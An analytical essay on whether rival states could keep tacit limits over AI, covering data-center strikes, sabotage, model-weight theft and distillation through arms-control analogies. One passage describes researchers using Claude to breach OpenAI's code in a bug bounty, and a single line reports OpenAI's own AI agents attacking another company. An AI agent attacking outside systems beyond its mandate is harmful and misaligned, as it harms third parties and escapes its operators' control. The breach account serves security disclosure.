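The table applies this to natural uranium and compares the work needed for the same quantity of uranium-235 at each level, assuming that the waste still contains 0.3 percent uranium-235.

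| Enrichment | Share of the work toward 90% already done | When Iran passed it |
|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | 59% | Again in July 2019 |
| 20% | 89% | First reached in 2010; resumed in January 2021 |
| 60% | 97% | Reached in April 2021 |
| 90% | 100% | No known production; inspectors found traces at 83.7% in 2023 |

Enriching uranium from 20 to 60 percent adds only 8 percent of the work of reaching weapons grade, though it looks like the largest step. When Iran reached a level that caused widespread alarm, it had almost no work left to do. Each step brought condemnation and further pressure, but no open military attack. Iran moved to 60 percent in response to an explosion at its Natanz plant, which it blamed on Israel.

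Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, more than four years after that jump. Israel pointed to Iran's growing stockpile and to intelligence that Iran was working toward a weapon. Iran had not recently reached a new enrichment level. Its stockpile enriched up to 60 percent then stood at 440.9 kilograms, potentially enough for ten bombs, as the Associated Press reports in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). Nobody could have predicted the date of the attack from the limits governments had set.

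The bombing also ended the measurements. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since, so the IAEA hasn't been able to verify what happened to the stockpile. Israel and the United States attacked again in February 2026, in a war that also hit nuclear facilities. In November, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring couldn't proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks. The IAEA is "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it has never inspected, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). It doesn't know the plant's exact location. Inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the 2025 strikes began.

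This is a discouraging precedent for anyone hoping to enforce a capability threshold by force. While inspectors had access, they could measure how close Iran was to the threshold, but outside powers disagreed about what to do as it got closer. After the strikes, those powers could no longer tell how close Iran was.

### From weapons in space to behavior in space

China and Russia have long proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space. The United States objects that their draft doesn't adequately define such weapons and has no robust means of verification. Space weapons are hard to define. For example, a spacecraft with a robotic arm for removing debris could use the arm to disable a satellite, as Raju (2026) notes in *Space security governance*, a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook.

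Several years ago the United States and its allies stopped trying to classify space objects and began identifying responsible and irresponsible behavior, as the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* describes. The UN General Assembly took this approach in its December 2020 resolution 75/36, *Reducing space threats through norms, rules and principles of responsible behaviours*. In it, the Assembly acknowledges how hard it is to verify the capabilities of space objects that have both civilian and military uses, and asks governments which actions they consider responsible, irresponsible or threatening. The resolution doesn't prohibit any actions.

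In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, leaving more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. The following April, the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from Earth, and called on other nations to do the same (the White House's *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022)). Canada joined within weeks, and other countries, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, followed that year. By January 2025, 37 countries had joined, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* (2025).

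In December 2022 the General Assembly endorsed the pledge by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against it and India abstained. Only those three countries and the United States have ever conducted such tests, so none of the countries that followed the United States in making the pledge had ever conducted one.

The objections had some substance. *Developments in space governance and the impact of the war in Ukraine* (Raju) reports that Iran called the pledge hypocritical because the United States had itself destroyed a satellite in 2008, and that China thought it too narrow because countries could still develop and deploy the same missiles. *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban* (Foye and Rosa Hernández, 2022) summarizes the opponents' shared complaint that the United States already had the capability it was asking others not to test. In the UN General Assembly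 First Committee (2022), Russia's delegate argued that the wider effort to define responsible behavior would entrench rules favoring Western states and legitimize combat in space. Sri Lanka abstained from the vote on missile tests because the text did not cover research, production or use.

The pledge is narrow. A country can still fire a missile at an empty point in space, as Russia did several times before 2021, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*. It can also use the weapon in a war. The Secure World Foundation thinks destructive tests have limited military value, because the debris threatens everyone's satellites, including the testing country's own.

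As a limit, though, the pledge has most of the qualities that the reasoning about acts recommends. It is clear whether a missile has broken up a satellite, and many countries can track the debris and work out who fired. No destructive test is known to have occurred between the pledge and January 2025, but this is only mildly encouraging because there were just four in the fifteen years from 2007 to 2021. At that rate, the chance of seeing none in two and three-quarter years is e^(−0.73), or 48 percent, even if the pledge had no effect.

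Meanwhile, states continue to compete in hardware, which a rule about debris could not prevent. In 2025 the United States began its Golden Dome missile defense project, which is to include interceptors in orbit. Raju writes that this would be the first time any state openly deployed weapons in space, and that it gives China and Russia reasons to pursue similar systems.

### Counting battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 is the most useful counterexample, because it set numerical limits on military capability and worked for more than a decade. It capped the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No battleship could exceed 35,000 tons.

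The parties didn't need inspectors because a battleship takes years to build in a shipyard that foreigners can often see, and each navy had only a few dozen at most. The parties also agreed on a definition of tonnage and had to notify one another when they laid down a replacement. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, had helped the negotiations by proposing that the navies stop where they were and keep roughly their existing ratio. On a continuous scale, the status quo is about the most natural focal point.

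Even so, the final terms took hard bargaining. Japan wanted 70 percent of American naval strength and settled for 60, after the United States and Britain agreed not to fortify most of their western Pacific bases further. American codebreakers had read Japan's instructions and knew that it would accept 60 if pressed. Rivals who weren't negotiating would have had little chance of settling on that figure.

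All five governments had a strong reason to comply, since the treaty spared them a very expensive building race. But it limited the size of each cruiser to 10,000 tons without limiting the number of cruisers. The navies promptly began building cruisers of almost exactly 10,000 tons. Some Italian and Japanese cruisers exceeded the limit by a thousand tons or more, which was much harder to see from the dockside than an extra ship. The powers limited total cruiser tonnage in the London treaty of 1930. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the system, and the tonnage limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

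The London treaty also limited acts by forbidding submarines to sink merchant ships without first getting the crew and passengers to safety, except in a few circumstances such as resistance to search. This rule had no expiry date, and anyone could recognize a breach, but it lasted no better than the tonnage limits. Germany abandoned it early in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. A submarine that surfaces to evacuate a freighter is easy to sink, so obeying the rule meant giving up most of the weapon's value.

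### What the limits that held had in common

Sorting the cases by the kind of limit doesn't separate the successes from the failures. Measurement and the cost of restraint do somewhat better.

| Limit | Kind | Could rivals tell? | Cost of keeping it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship tonnage | Level | Yes, by counting | High, but rivals saved money too | Held until 1936 |
| 150-kiloton ceiling | Level | Roughly, until on-site measurement | Low | Held despite accusations |
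| Iran's 2015 enrichment cap | Level | Yes, through inspectors | High, offset by sanctions relief | Held until the bargain broke down |
| Full-scale nuclear tests | Act | Yes, from abroad | Moderate, and lower after many tests | Mostly held after 1996 |
| Destructive satellite tests | Act | Yes, by tracking debris | Low | Too early to say |
| Sinking merchant ships without warning | Act | Yes | Very high in war | Collapsed |

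Governments had to negotiate the number for each limit on levels, and two of the three limits needed on-site inspection or measurement to settle doubts about compliance. They could state a limit on acts without negotiating a figure, and could often see a breach without anyone's permission. Neither advantage made limits on acts easier to obey, even for submarine captains, who knew exactly what the rule was.

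Inspection also depends on a continuing bargain. Iran admitted inspectors when it expected something in return, but barred them from its bombed sites when it expected further attacks. The 150-kiloton ceiling survived years of mistrust partly because neither side much wanted to exceed it. Both governments want more capable AI, so a ceiling low enough to matter would require them to give up something they value. In that respect it would be more like the battleship limit, but without ships to count. Compute thresholds are meant to provide something countable, but the same amount of compute yields more capability each year, whereas the battleship limit of 35,000 tons still meant the same size of ship in 1936.

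Six cases can't support a general law. Suppose three limits on acts had held and three limits on levels had failed. If the kind of limit made no difference, that split would still occur one time in twenty, because there are twenty ways to pick three cases from six. The actual split is far from perfect. Adding other cases, such as the 2015 American-Chinese pledge against commercial hacking, would help only if someone chose them by a rule rather than for their fame.

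The selection of cases is probably also skewed because governments tend to renounce acts they don't much want to commit, such as creating debris in orbits their own satellites use, and to negotiate ceilings for weapons they want to keep. Limits on acts might therefore last longer on average even if it made no difference that acts are more distinct than levels. The cases also consist mostly of negotiated or publicly declared limits, because tacit ones leave fewer records. They reasonably support the modest claim that rivals who can't negotiate or inspect will find it easier to settle on a limit defined by a visible act than on one defined by a number. They provide much less evidence about whether rivals will keep to the limit once doing so requires a large sacrifice.

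## Do rivals treat attacks on data centers as a line?

Few acts in an AI rivalry would be easier to recognize, or to answer in kind, than a missile strike on a data center, so data centers are a strong candidate for a target that rivals would spare without negotiating. Until recently there was little evidence of whether they would. Russia aimed some of its first cruise missiles of 2022 at Ukrainian government data centers, according to CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), but attacks on commercial sites became common only in 2026, in two separate wars.

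### Iran's strikes in the Gulf

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran retaliated across the region. On March 1, its drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Iran also damaged a third in Bahrain, perhaps by accident. According to The Conversation's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers*, no country had deliberately targeted commercial data centers in wartime before.

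The strikes damaged the buildings, disrupted their power and set off fire suppression systems, which caused water damage. Banks in the Emirates had widespread problems. In September, AWS concluded that it could not recover data stored only at two of the sites, though most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or surviving copies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

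Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed that the sites supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. The American military does rely on AI, including for its strikes on Iran, and much of that computing runs on Amazon's cloud. But American rules require cloud companies to keep military data in the United States or on military bases unless they get special permission, so it isn't clear that the sites in the Gulf held any. The Conversation suggests that Iran may have wanted to punish the Emirates for its American ties or unsettle the world economy, or may have hit what it could reach. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the Emirates and Bahrain, and some of those that got through hit airports and hotels. Iran evidently didn't treat data centers as off limits, though it may not have singled them out.

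On March 11 a missile, apparently American or Israeli, also struck a data center in Tehran that belonged to the state-run Bank Sepah. According to the Washington Times (2026), what seems to be the same site handled most of the Revolutionary Guard's pay. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* reports that Iran then declared eighteen technology companies legitimate military targets. At the start of April, a drone reportedly hit an Amazon site in Bahrain, and Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai.

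The Revolutionary Guard also reportedly threatened the Stargate campus, a huge AI site under construction in the Emirates, if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid. A threat like this can help to create a limit, because it ties the safety of a target on one side to the safety of a target on the other. But Iran paired an AI campus with a power grid, treating the campus as one of many valuable things it could threaten, with no special rules for AI sites. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables serving them would be targets if the fighting resumed.

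### Russia, Ukraine and Yandex

On the night of September 17, Russia attacked the De Novo data center in Kyiv. *Russia Just Struck the Eyes of NATO's War Machine in Ukraine* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a military expert who expected the attack to hamper intelligence data processing. A week later, an attack on Kyiv's Solomianskyi district killed at least three people and injured seven, including a child. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reports that 100,000 households had their internet access disrupted.

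Ukraine responded in kind in October, when its drones knocked out three data centers belonging to Yandex, a company often compared to Google. People across Russia had trouble sending email, making payments and navigating. The sites also housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which use Nvidia A100 chips that Russia will struggle to replace. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to set back Russian AI but barely affect the global race, since Russia may be three to five years behind the United States and China. Within days, Ukraine also hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building.

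CEOBS, a charity that studies the environmental effects of war, cites an NBC News report for a conservative estimate of 27 attacks on data centers by October 17, and says more followed. On October 18 someone tried to set fire to a data center in Vilnius, Lithuania, a NATO member that is not at war. Some in Lithuania blamed Russia. The arsonists were probably after equipment for Starlink, the satellite internet service, so we can learn little about AI from the attempt. But it suggests what an attack outside a war might look like, since a state can deny hiring an arsonist much more easily than firing a missile.

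### Was there a limit to break?

Nothing suggests that Iran and its enemies expected each other to leave data centers alone. They were already bombing each other, and each found a reason to hit particular buildings.

The war in Ukraine offers somewhat better evidence of a limit that broke, but it is more likely that neither side had thought much about data centers as a category until September. Ukraine seems to have left Yandex alone until Russia attacked data centers in Kyiv, even though Ukrainian drones had been attacking Russian oil refineries since early 2024. But refineries help pay for Russia's war, so Ukraine may just have had better uses for its drones. Russia had also struck government data centers in 2022, and in 2024 Ukrainian hackers had destroyed the data in one linked to Russia's military industry.

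Ukraine's response supports part of the reasoning about limits on acts. Once Russia had hit data centers, Ukraine had an obvious way to respond in kind, and everyone could recognize it as retaliation. But the exchange has not visibly restored restraint. Retaliation in kind works best when the two sides have similar amounts to lose and aren't already trying to do each other as much damage as they can.

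The attacks may still weaken a limit elsewhere. Rivals often base limits on precedent, and it is natural for them to refrain from something nobody has ever done. That precedent no longer exists for attacks on commercial data centers in wartime. O'Brien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, thinks the Yandex strikes will change what countries consider a legitimate strategic target, and also expects attacks on data centers in conflicts short of war. There is little evidence for the second prediction so far, but if it comes true, it will matter more for the United States and China than anything that has happened in the Gulf or Ukraine.

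None of the attackers claimed to be stopping an enemy from developing more powerful AI, and the targets mostly ran banks, websites and other ordinary services. The Yandex supercomputers came closest to being AI targets, but they use A100 chips, which date from 2020. The events of 2026 show fairly clearly that data centers are not off limits in war, but they don't show what a government at peace would do if it feared the system a rival was training.

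### Why quiet between Washington and Beijing proves little

As far as anyone has reported, neither the United States nor China has ever bombed the other's data centers. But the two countries have not fought openly since the Korean War, and in peacetime they don't bomb anything on each other's territory, so the lack of attacks doesn't show that they treat data centers as a special line.

This record is only weak evidence of a limit specific to data centers, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that without such a limit, there would be a 2 percent chance each year of one country bombing the other's data centers, and that with a limit there would be no chance. Four years without an attack would then be 92 percent likely without a limit and certain with one. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should raise their estimate of the chance of a limit only from 50 to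 52 percent.

No American or Chinese leader is known to have considered a strike on the other country's AI data centers and decided against it. The Korean War provides better evidence of restraint, because Stalin had a reason to approve attacks on the American rear and declined. Nobody can rule out covert sabotage of data centers either, since a victim that noticed it might keep quiet, as Washington did about the Soviet pilots over Korea.

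If there is a limit, it may be on attacking a rival's territory rather than on attacking data centers as such. The Modern War Institute points out that most American and Chinese sites will be inside their own countries' borders, which protects them from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks." A border is a better focal point than a type of building. In the Korean War, for example, American pilots left everything north of the Yalu alone, so they did not have to distinguish a Chinese airfield from a Chinese warehouse.

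If rivals treat the national border as the line, data centers abroad are more exposed. American and Chinese companies are both investing heavily in data centers in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore. The Modern War Institute finds it hard to imagine China attacking Malaysia, but thinks Beijing might use other kinds of pressure to deny American companies access to sites there. In southern Taiwan, an invading army could seize new AI data centers intact. Neither denying access nor seizing a site would break a rule against bombing data centers. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that where to build has become a strategic choice, and the Gulf strikes support that view.

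### Stokes on striking Chinese data centers

The MAIM proposal had already included strikes on data centers among the ways that rivals might sabotage each other's AI projects. The idea drew fresh attention after the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* in August 2026. Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, assumes that artificial general intelligence is imminent or already exists and asks what Washington and Beijing would do. He doesn't predict whether or when it will arrive.

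If China were about to win the AI race, Stokes wants Washington to consider diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and, at the extreme, military strikes on the data centers that train and run the Chinese system. The strikes could come before the system was finished. Officials would have to decide which sites to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, a French account, quotes the paper's description of strikes as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

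Headlines such as The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) are accurate, but they suggest stronger support for strikes than the paper gives. The published recommendation is to hold an exercise that tests "when and how the United States might intervene." Stokes also argues that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because that country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power. This makes the case for bombing weaker than if the first country to build AGI were sure to control the other.

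Like MAIM, this would respond to a level of capability with a highly visible act, but the paper concedes that AGI's emergence may be "neither discrete nor observable." Stokes therefore also recommends better ways to track what goes into AGI and how well frontier systems perform. An American president might have to order the attack based on estimates of capability, while China would be certain it had been bombed.

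Stokes treats bombing data centers as a line. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as saying that it would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries. He is less worried about sabotage by cyberattack, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation." He is one analyst outside government, but the distinction he draws is notable because he is willing to contemplate both kinds of attack.

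The Chinese response that attracted attention was unofficial. 观察者网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), a commentary published by a Chinese news site, describes the data centers as civilian infrastructure and accuses the think tank of pushing technological competition to the brink of armed conflict. Another version, 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), acknowledges that a think tank's report is not government policy. It also quotes William Hartung, an American arms analyst, who thought it extremely reckless to strike Chinese data centers over how China might use them in the future.

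Neither the US nor China seems to have said publicly how it would treat an attack on its AI data centers. They may not need to, since both surely know that a foreign missile that destroyed a data center in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an armed attack, whatever the building was for.

A statement would help most on cyberattacks, but the existing ones, such as the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, are general. In 2015 a United Nations panel of experts from twenty countries, including the United States and China, agreed that states should not use cyber operations to damage one another's critical infrastructure. That norm is voluntary, and the panel did not settle whether an AI data center counts as critical infrastructure.

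### The precedent of Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the best-known case of one state secretly wrecking another's equipment with code. Security researchers discovered the worm in 2010, after it had damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. Iran replaced roughly a thousand centrifuges, and its engineers reportedly spent months blaming the failures on bad parts and on each other. Journalists have traced the worm to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it.

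Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet, and its president played down the damage. In the following years, hackers linked to Iran disrupted the websites of American banks and wiped tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Arabia's national oil company. Many analysts think these attacks were at least partly a reply to Stuxnet. If so, the reply was late, deniable and aimed at different kinds of targets, so it did little to show which acts Iran would tolerate.

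When Israel and the United States bombed the same nuclear program fifteen years later, in June 2025, Iran responded with missiles. It fired at Israel on the first day of the Israeli attack, and at an American base in Qatar the day after American bombers joined in. The comparison is imperfect, because Israel also killed Iranian generals and scientists, and relations were far worse than in 2010. Still, the earlier operation also destroyed centrifuges without drawing missiles, which suggests that the line governments react to depends more on whether an attack is open than on whether it destroys equipment.

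This suggests that a limit on missile strikes could hold, but that it would leave AI projects open to sabotage. The covert steps described in MAIM would fall on the tolerated side. But Iran had few good ways to hurt the United States in 2010. China has many more, and might not react as quietly to losing a frontier training run. Stuxnet also spread far beyond Natanz, to tens of thousands of computers that its makers presumably did not mean to infect, and a similar accident in a large cloud company's networks could do much more harm.

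### Telling a spy from a saboteur

An intruder who wants to damage a data center through its network first has to get in, look around and avoid notice, just as a spy does. A victim who discovers him at this stage may be unable to tell whether he intends to spy or to do damage, and he can change his mind later.

Governments have long tolerated a good deal of spying. In an example from Just Security, Chinese intelligence spent months copying the security clearance files of millions of people from the US Office of Personnel Management, a theft revealed in 2015. The US government was furious but treated the breach as espionage, which it also practices. The files had obvious intelligence value, and the breach caused no physical damage.

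In February 2024, American agencies judged that a Chinese hacking group known as Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt services such as energy, water and transport in a crisis, partly because its targets made little sense for ordinary spying. The group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. China denied involvement.

This test fails for an AI data center. A water utility has few secrets, so a foreign intruder there looks like a saboteur. A laboratory's servers may hold some of the most valuable secrets in the world as well as the controls for a training run that a rival would want to ruin, so an intruder there could be a spy or a saboteur. The same is true of Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud computing platform, which a rival would have reason both to spy on and to disable. Hackers reportedly broke into it in November 2026, as Ma (2026) describes in *After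 the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks*.

With so little to go on, officials will rely heavily on what they already believed. Suppose investigators find that an intruder has reached the controls for a data center's cooling, and that 80 percent of saboteurs would go there, as would 20 percent of spies while exploring. If officials previously thought that 5 percent of intruders were saboteurs and the rest were spies, they should now put the chance of sabotage at 17 percent. That probably calls for a protest and a cleanup. If they made the same discovery during a crisis over Taiwan, when they already put the chance at 30 percent, it would rise to 63 percent, and the intrusion would look like the start of an attack.

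The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, describes a scenario in which some officials interpret an ambiguous intrusion as preparation for a wider conflict, others warn against retaliating without proof, and the accused government denies everything. Neither side has evidence definitive enough to change its mind, and escalation becomes more likely.

Rivals could reduce the danger by keeping their spies out of power and cooling systems, which spies don't need to enter to steal secrets. Each side could sometimes see that the other's intruders had stayed out of these systems, and this might grow into a limit without any talks. But the limit would not protect the training run itself, because an intruder who can copy a model's weights may also be able to corrupt them. The victim would have to trust that the intruder came only to steal.

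## Is stealing model weights a line or ordinary spying?

Stealing a model's weights looks like a very distinct act. In Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes an AI model as "just a large file of numbers on a server." Anyone who copies the whole file has the model, but half the file is nearly useless because the numbers only work together. A rule against stealing weights would therefore be like the rule "no gas," with no amount to negotiate.

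RAND (2024) was the first systematic study of weight theft, based partly on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. It focused on the weights because they contain the results of all the expensive work of building a model. OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million on training GPT-4, and Google nearly $200 million on Gemini Ultra. A thief would need only the chips to run the model and a description of its basic structure, which the weights may reveal. RAND estimated that running a stolen model would have cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The developer could no longer monitor or restrict its use.

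The size of the file gives the owner some protection. An engineer can memorize a model's basic structure, but the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy two terabytes in about four and a half hours. If the laboratory physically limited that connection to one megabit per second, the same theft would take 185 days. RAND recommends limits of this kind.

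Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 distinct ways to attack the weights. It summarizes a RAND report co-written by the security company's chief executive. Possible attackers range from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and that the necessary defenses might take five years to develop and install.

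### Laboratory security in 2026

Two years into that period, three researchers from Hacktron AI, a small security company, got into OpenAI's internal code while taking part in its bug bounty program. The fullest account is in 张's *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. On July 23 the researchers discovered a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's discussion forum. They asked a version of Claude Opus 4.8 available to qualified security professionals to write code exploiting the flaw, but it failed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day the new model had found a way in.

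From the forum's server, the researchers obtained the digital tokens that show a user has logged in. The tokens unexpectedly worked on ChatGPT too, and some belonged to OpenAI employees with access to the company's main code repository. The repository held valuable algorithms but no model weights. The team stopped and reported the flaws to OpenAI (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI paid them $6,500 and fixed the flaws. After this breach and an incident in which its own AI agents had attacked another company, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work.

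In the breach, three people with ordinary resources made a lot of progress in two days. This doesn't prove that a state could have taken the weights, which OpenAI may guard much better than its code. But Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, infers that a state's hackers could easily steal the labs' secrets.

There is less evidence that states have succeeded. By early 2024 RAND knew of one leading model that had leaked irreversibly, and arguably a second. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, and people with authorized access seem to have leaked them. Google reported in February 2026 that state hacking groups had not breached frontier models (Paganini, *Google: state-backed hackers exploit Gemini AI*, 2026). American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI secrets to benefit two Chinese companies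 (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026), but that case concerned chips and data center software.

As far as anyone has reported, no state has stolen the weights of a leading closed model. This is only mildly reassuring, because thefts can stay hidden. If each theft had a one in four chance of becoming public, there would be a 42 percent chance that three thefts all stayed hidden.

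### Why a theft might bring no response

Weight theft is much harder to notice than a missile strike, because the laboratory still has its own copy and may not know about the theft unless it spots the outgoing data. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish.

The victim may also keep quiet. An AI company that admits to losing its most valuable asset will alarm its customers and investors, and a government that makes an accusation may have to reveal how it knows and then face demands to respond. The Hacktron breach was harmless and the hackers reported it themselves, yet the public learned of it only in mid-September, nearly two months later. Anthropic has proposed that American developers be required to report serious security incidents to a federal agency within 15 days, according to The Decoder. This would help Washington learn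 of a theft, but Beijing still wouldn't know whether Washington had noticed, which would weaken any tacit limit.

Even a theft that everyone knows about might count as ordinary spying. Aschenbrenner compares losing the weights to the Nazis' getting a copy of every bomb made at Los Alamos. The Soviet Union did steal the design of the American plutonium bomb, with the help of the physicist Klaus Fuchs, and tested a close copy in 1949. Britain imprisoned Fuchs, and the United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for their part in Soviet atomic espionage. Neither government retaliated against the Soviet Union for the theft itself. If that theft was still spying, it is hard to see why stealing a model would automatically be worse. Stealing a model would also fall well below armed conflict, the limit that Fischerkeller thinks states observe in cyberspace.

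A state that steals model weights cannot undo the theft as it could withdraw troops or return a captured ship, because nobody can verify that it has deleted every copy.

### Buying the answers instead

A rival can use distillation to acquire some of a stronger model's abilities without obtaining its weights. It sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, gives an early example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by Alibaba.

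The university researchers described their distillation openly in an academic paper. Distillation isn't illegal, and developers all over the world use it, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. A university project like this one is also much smaller than what the American companies complain about. Lawfare reports that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude by Chinese laboratories, through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google described an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries.

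Anthropic's figures work out to about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. Each account may therefore look normal, so the offense lies in the total number of exchanges and in what the customer does with the answers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points to an even less visible method, in which a developer buys records of conversations that other people have already had with a model and never contacts the American company.

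### The accusation of September 2026

On September 8, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). In it, they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly sent many of their requests through a gray market of resellers, known as "transfer stations," to get around American companies' regional restrictions, and used software that switched to another route when one closed. According to the agencies, Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 in this way to train its Kimi-K3 model, and distillation is the core of the six companies' development strategy.

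Some details are odd. The agencies date DeepSeek's campaign to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models they say it targeted include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These problems don't make the main accusation false, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each reported distillation separately. But an accused government would use problems like these to dispute the accusation if the two sides ever had to agree on whether someone had crossed a line.

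The agencies call distillation "a legitimate and useful technique" and object to the aggressive, malicious and industrial-scale kind. Neither of the last two terms gives a rival a clear place to stop, because "industrial-scale" is a matter of degree and "malicious" depends on motive. A rule against opening accounts under false names would come closer to a difference in kind, but it would not cover purchased conversations, and a company would be better placed to enforce it than a state.

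The agencies also say only that the campaigns happened "likely with Chinese government awareness." The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that knowing about the campaigns is not the same as directing them. If Beijing only knew about them, Washington was objecting to Beijing's failure to restrain private companies, which is harder to retaliate against than an operation by Chinese intelligence.

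China rejected the accusation the next day, the Associated Press (2026) reported, and an embassy spokesman called it a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Beijing also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale. Earlier in the year, after the State Department told its diplomats to raise distillation with other governments, TechRadar cited an embassy statement that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property.

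In private, Chinese officials seem to have defended distillation itself. Commerce Department officials raised it with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to an American official cited by AsiaOne, the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Two governments can't share a limit on an act if they disagree about whether it is theft, even if both could easily recognize the act.

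### How much has distillation narrowed the gap?

The same American official said Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this and also credited advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, as saying that theft through distillation is "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress.

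The White House adviser Michael Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with the claim that distillation is the core of China's success, but both could be true if the copied abilities are narrow. According to the AsiaOne article, distillation also can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

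Almost everyone in this argument has an interest in the answer. American officials want to justify tighter controls, and people close to Chinese developers want credit for the engineering. A good test would be to train the same Chinese model with and without answers from American models and compare the results. Nobody seems to have published such a test on a frontier model.

### Theft, distillation and open weights compared

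According to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026), prominent American companies also base products on Chinese open models, which their makers publish for others to download. Researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* think China's embrace of such models is itself closing the gap. The table applies the earlier reasoning about acts to all three ways of getting a rival's abilities.

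| | Stealing weights | Distilling through paid access | Using openly released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it distinct? | Yes, since a thief either has a working copy or doesn't | Barely, since it depends on the number of answers and their use | Yes, but the owner permits it |
| Can the other side see it? | Often not | Partly: the company sees requests, but may not know who sent them or why | The release is public, though private use may not be |
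| Can the other side reply in kind? | Yes, but an American thief would gain less | Yes, with the same problem | Both sides already do it |

Stealing weights does best on distinctness, but the last row is a problem for it. A state can threaten to steal weights in return, but a country with better models gains little by stealing worse ones, especially if many are free to download. Washington would have to respond in another way, such as with sanctions, chip controls or a cyberattack, and the two sides might disagree about whether the response was proportionate.

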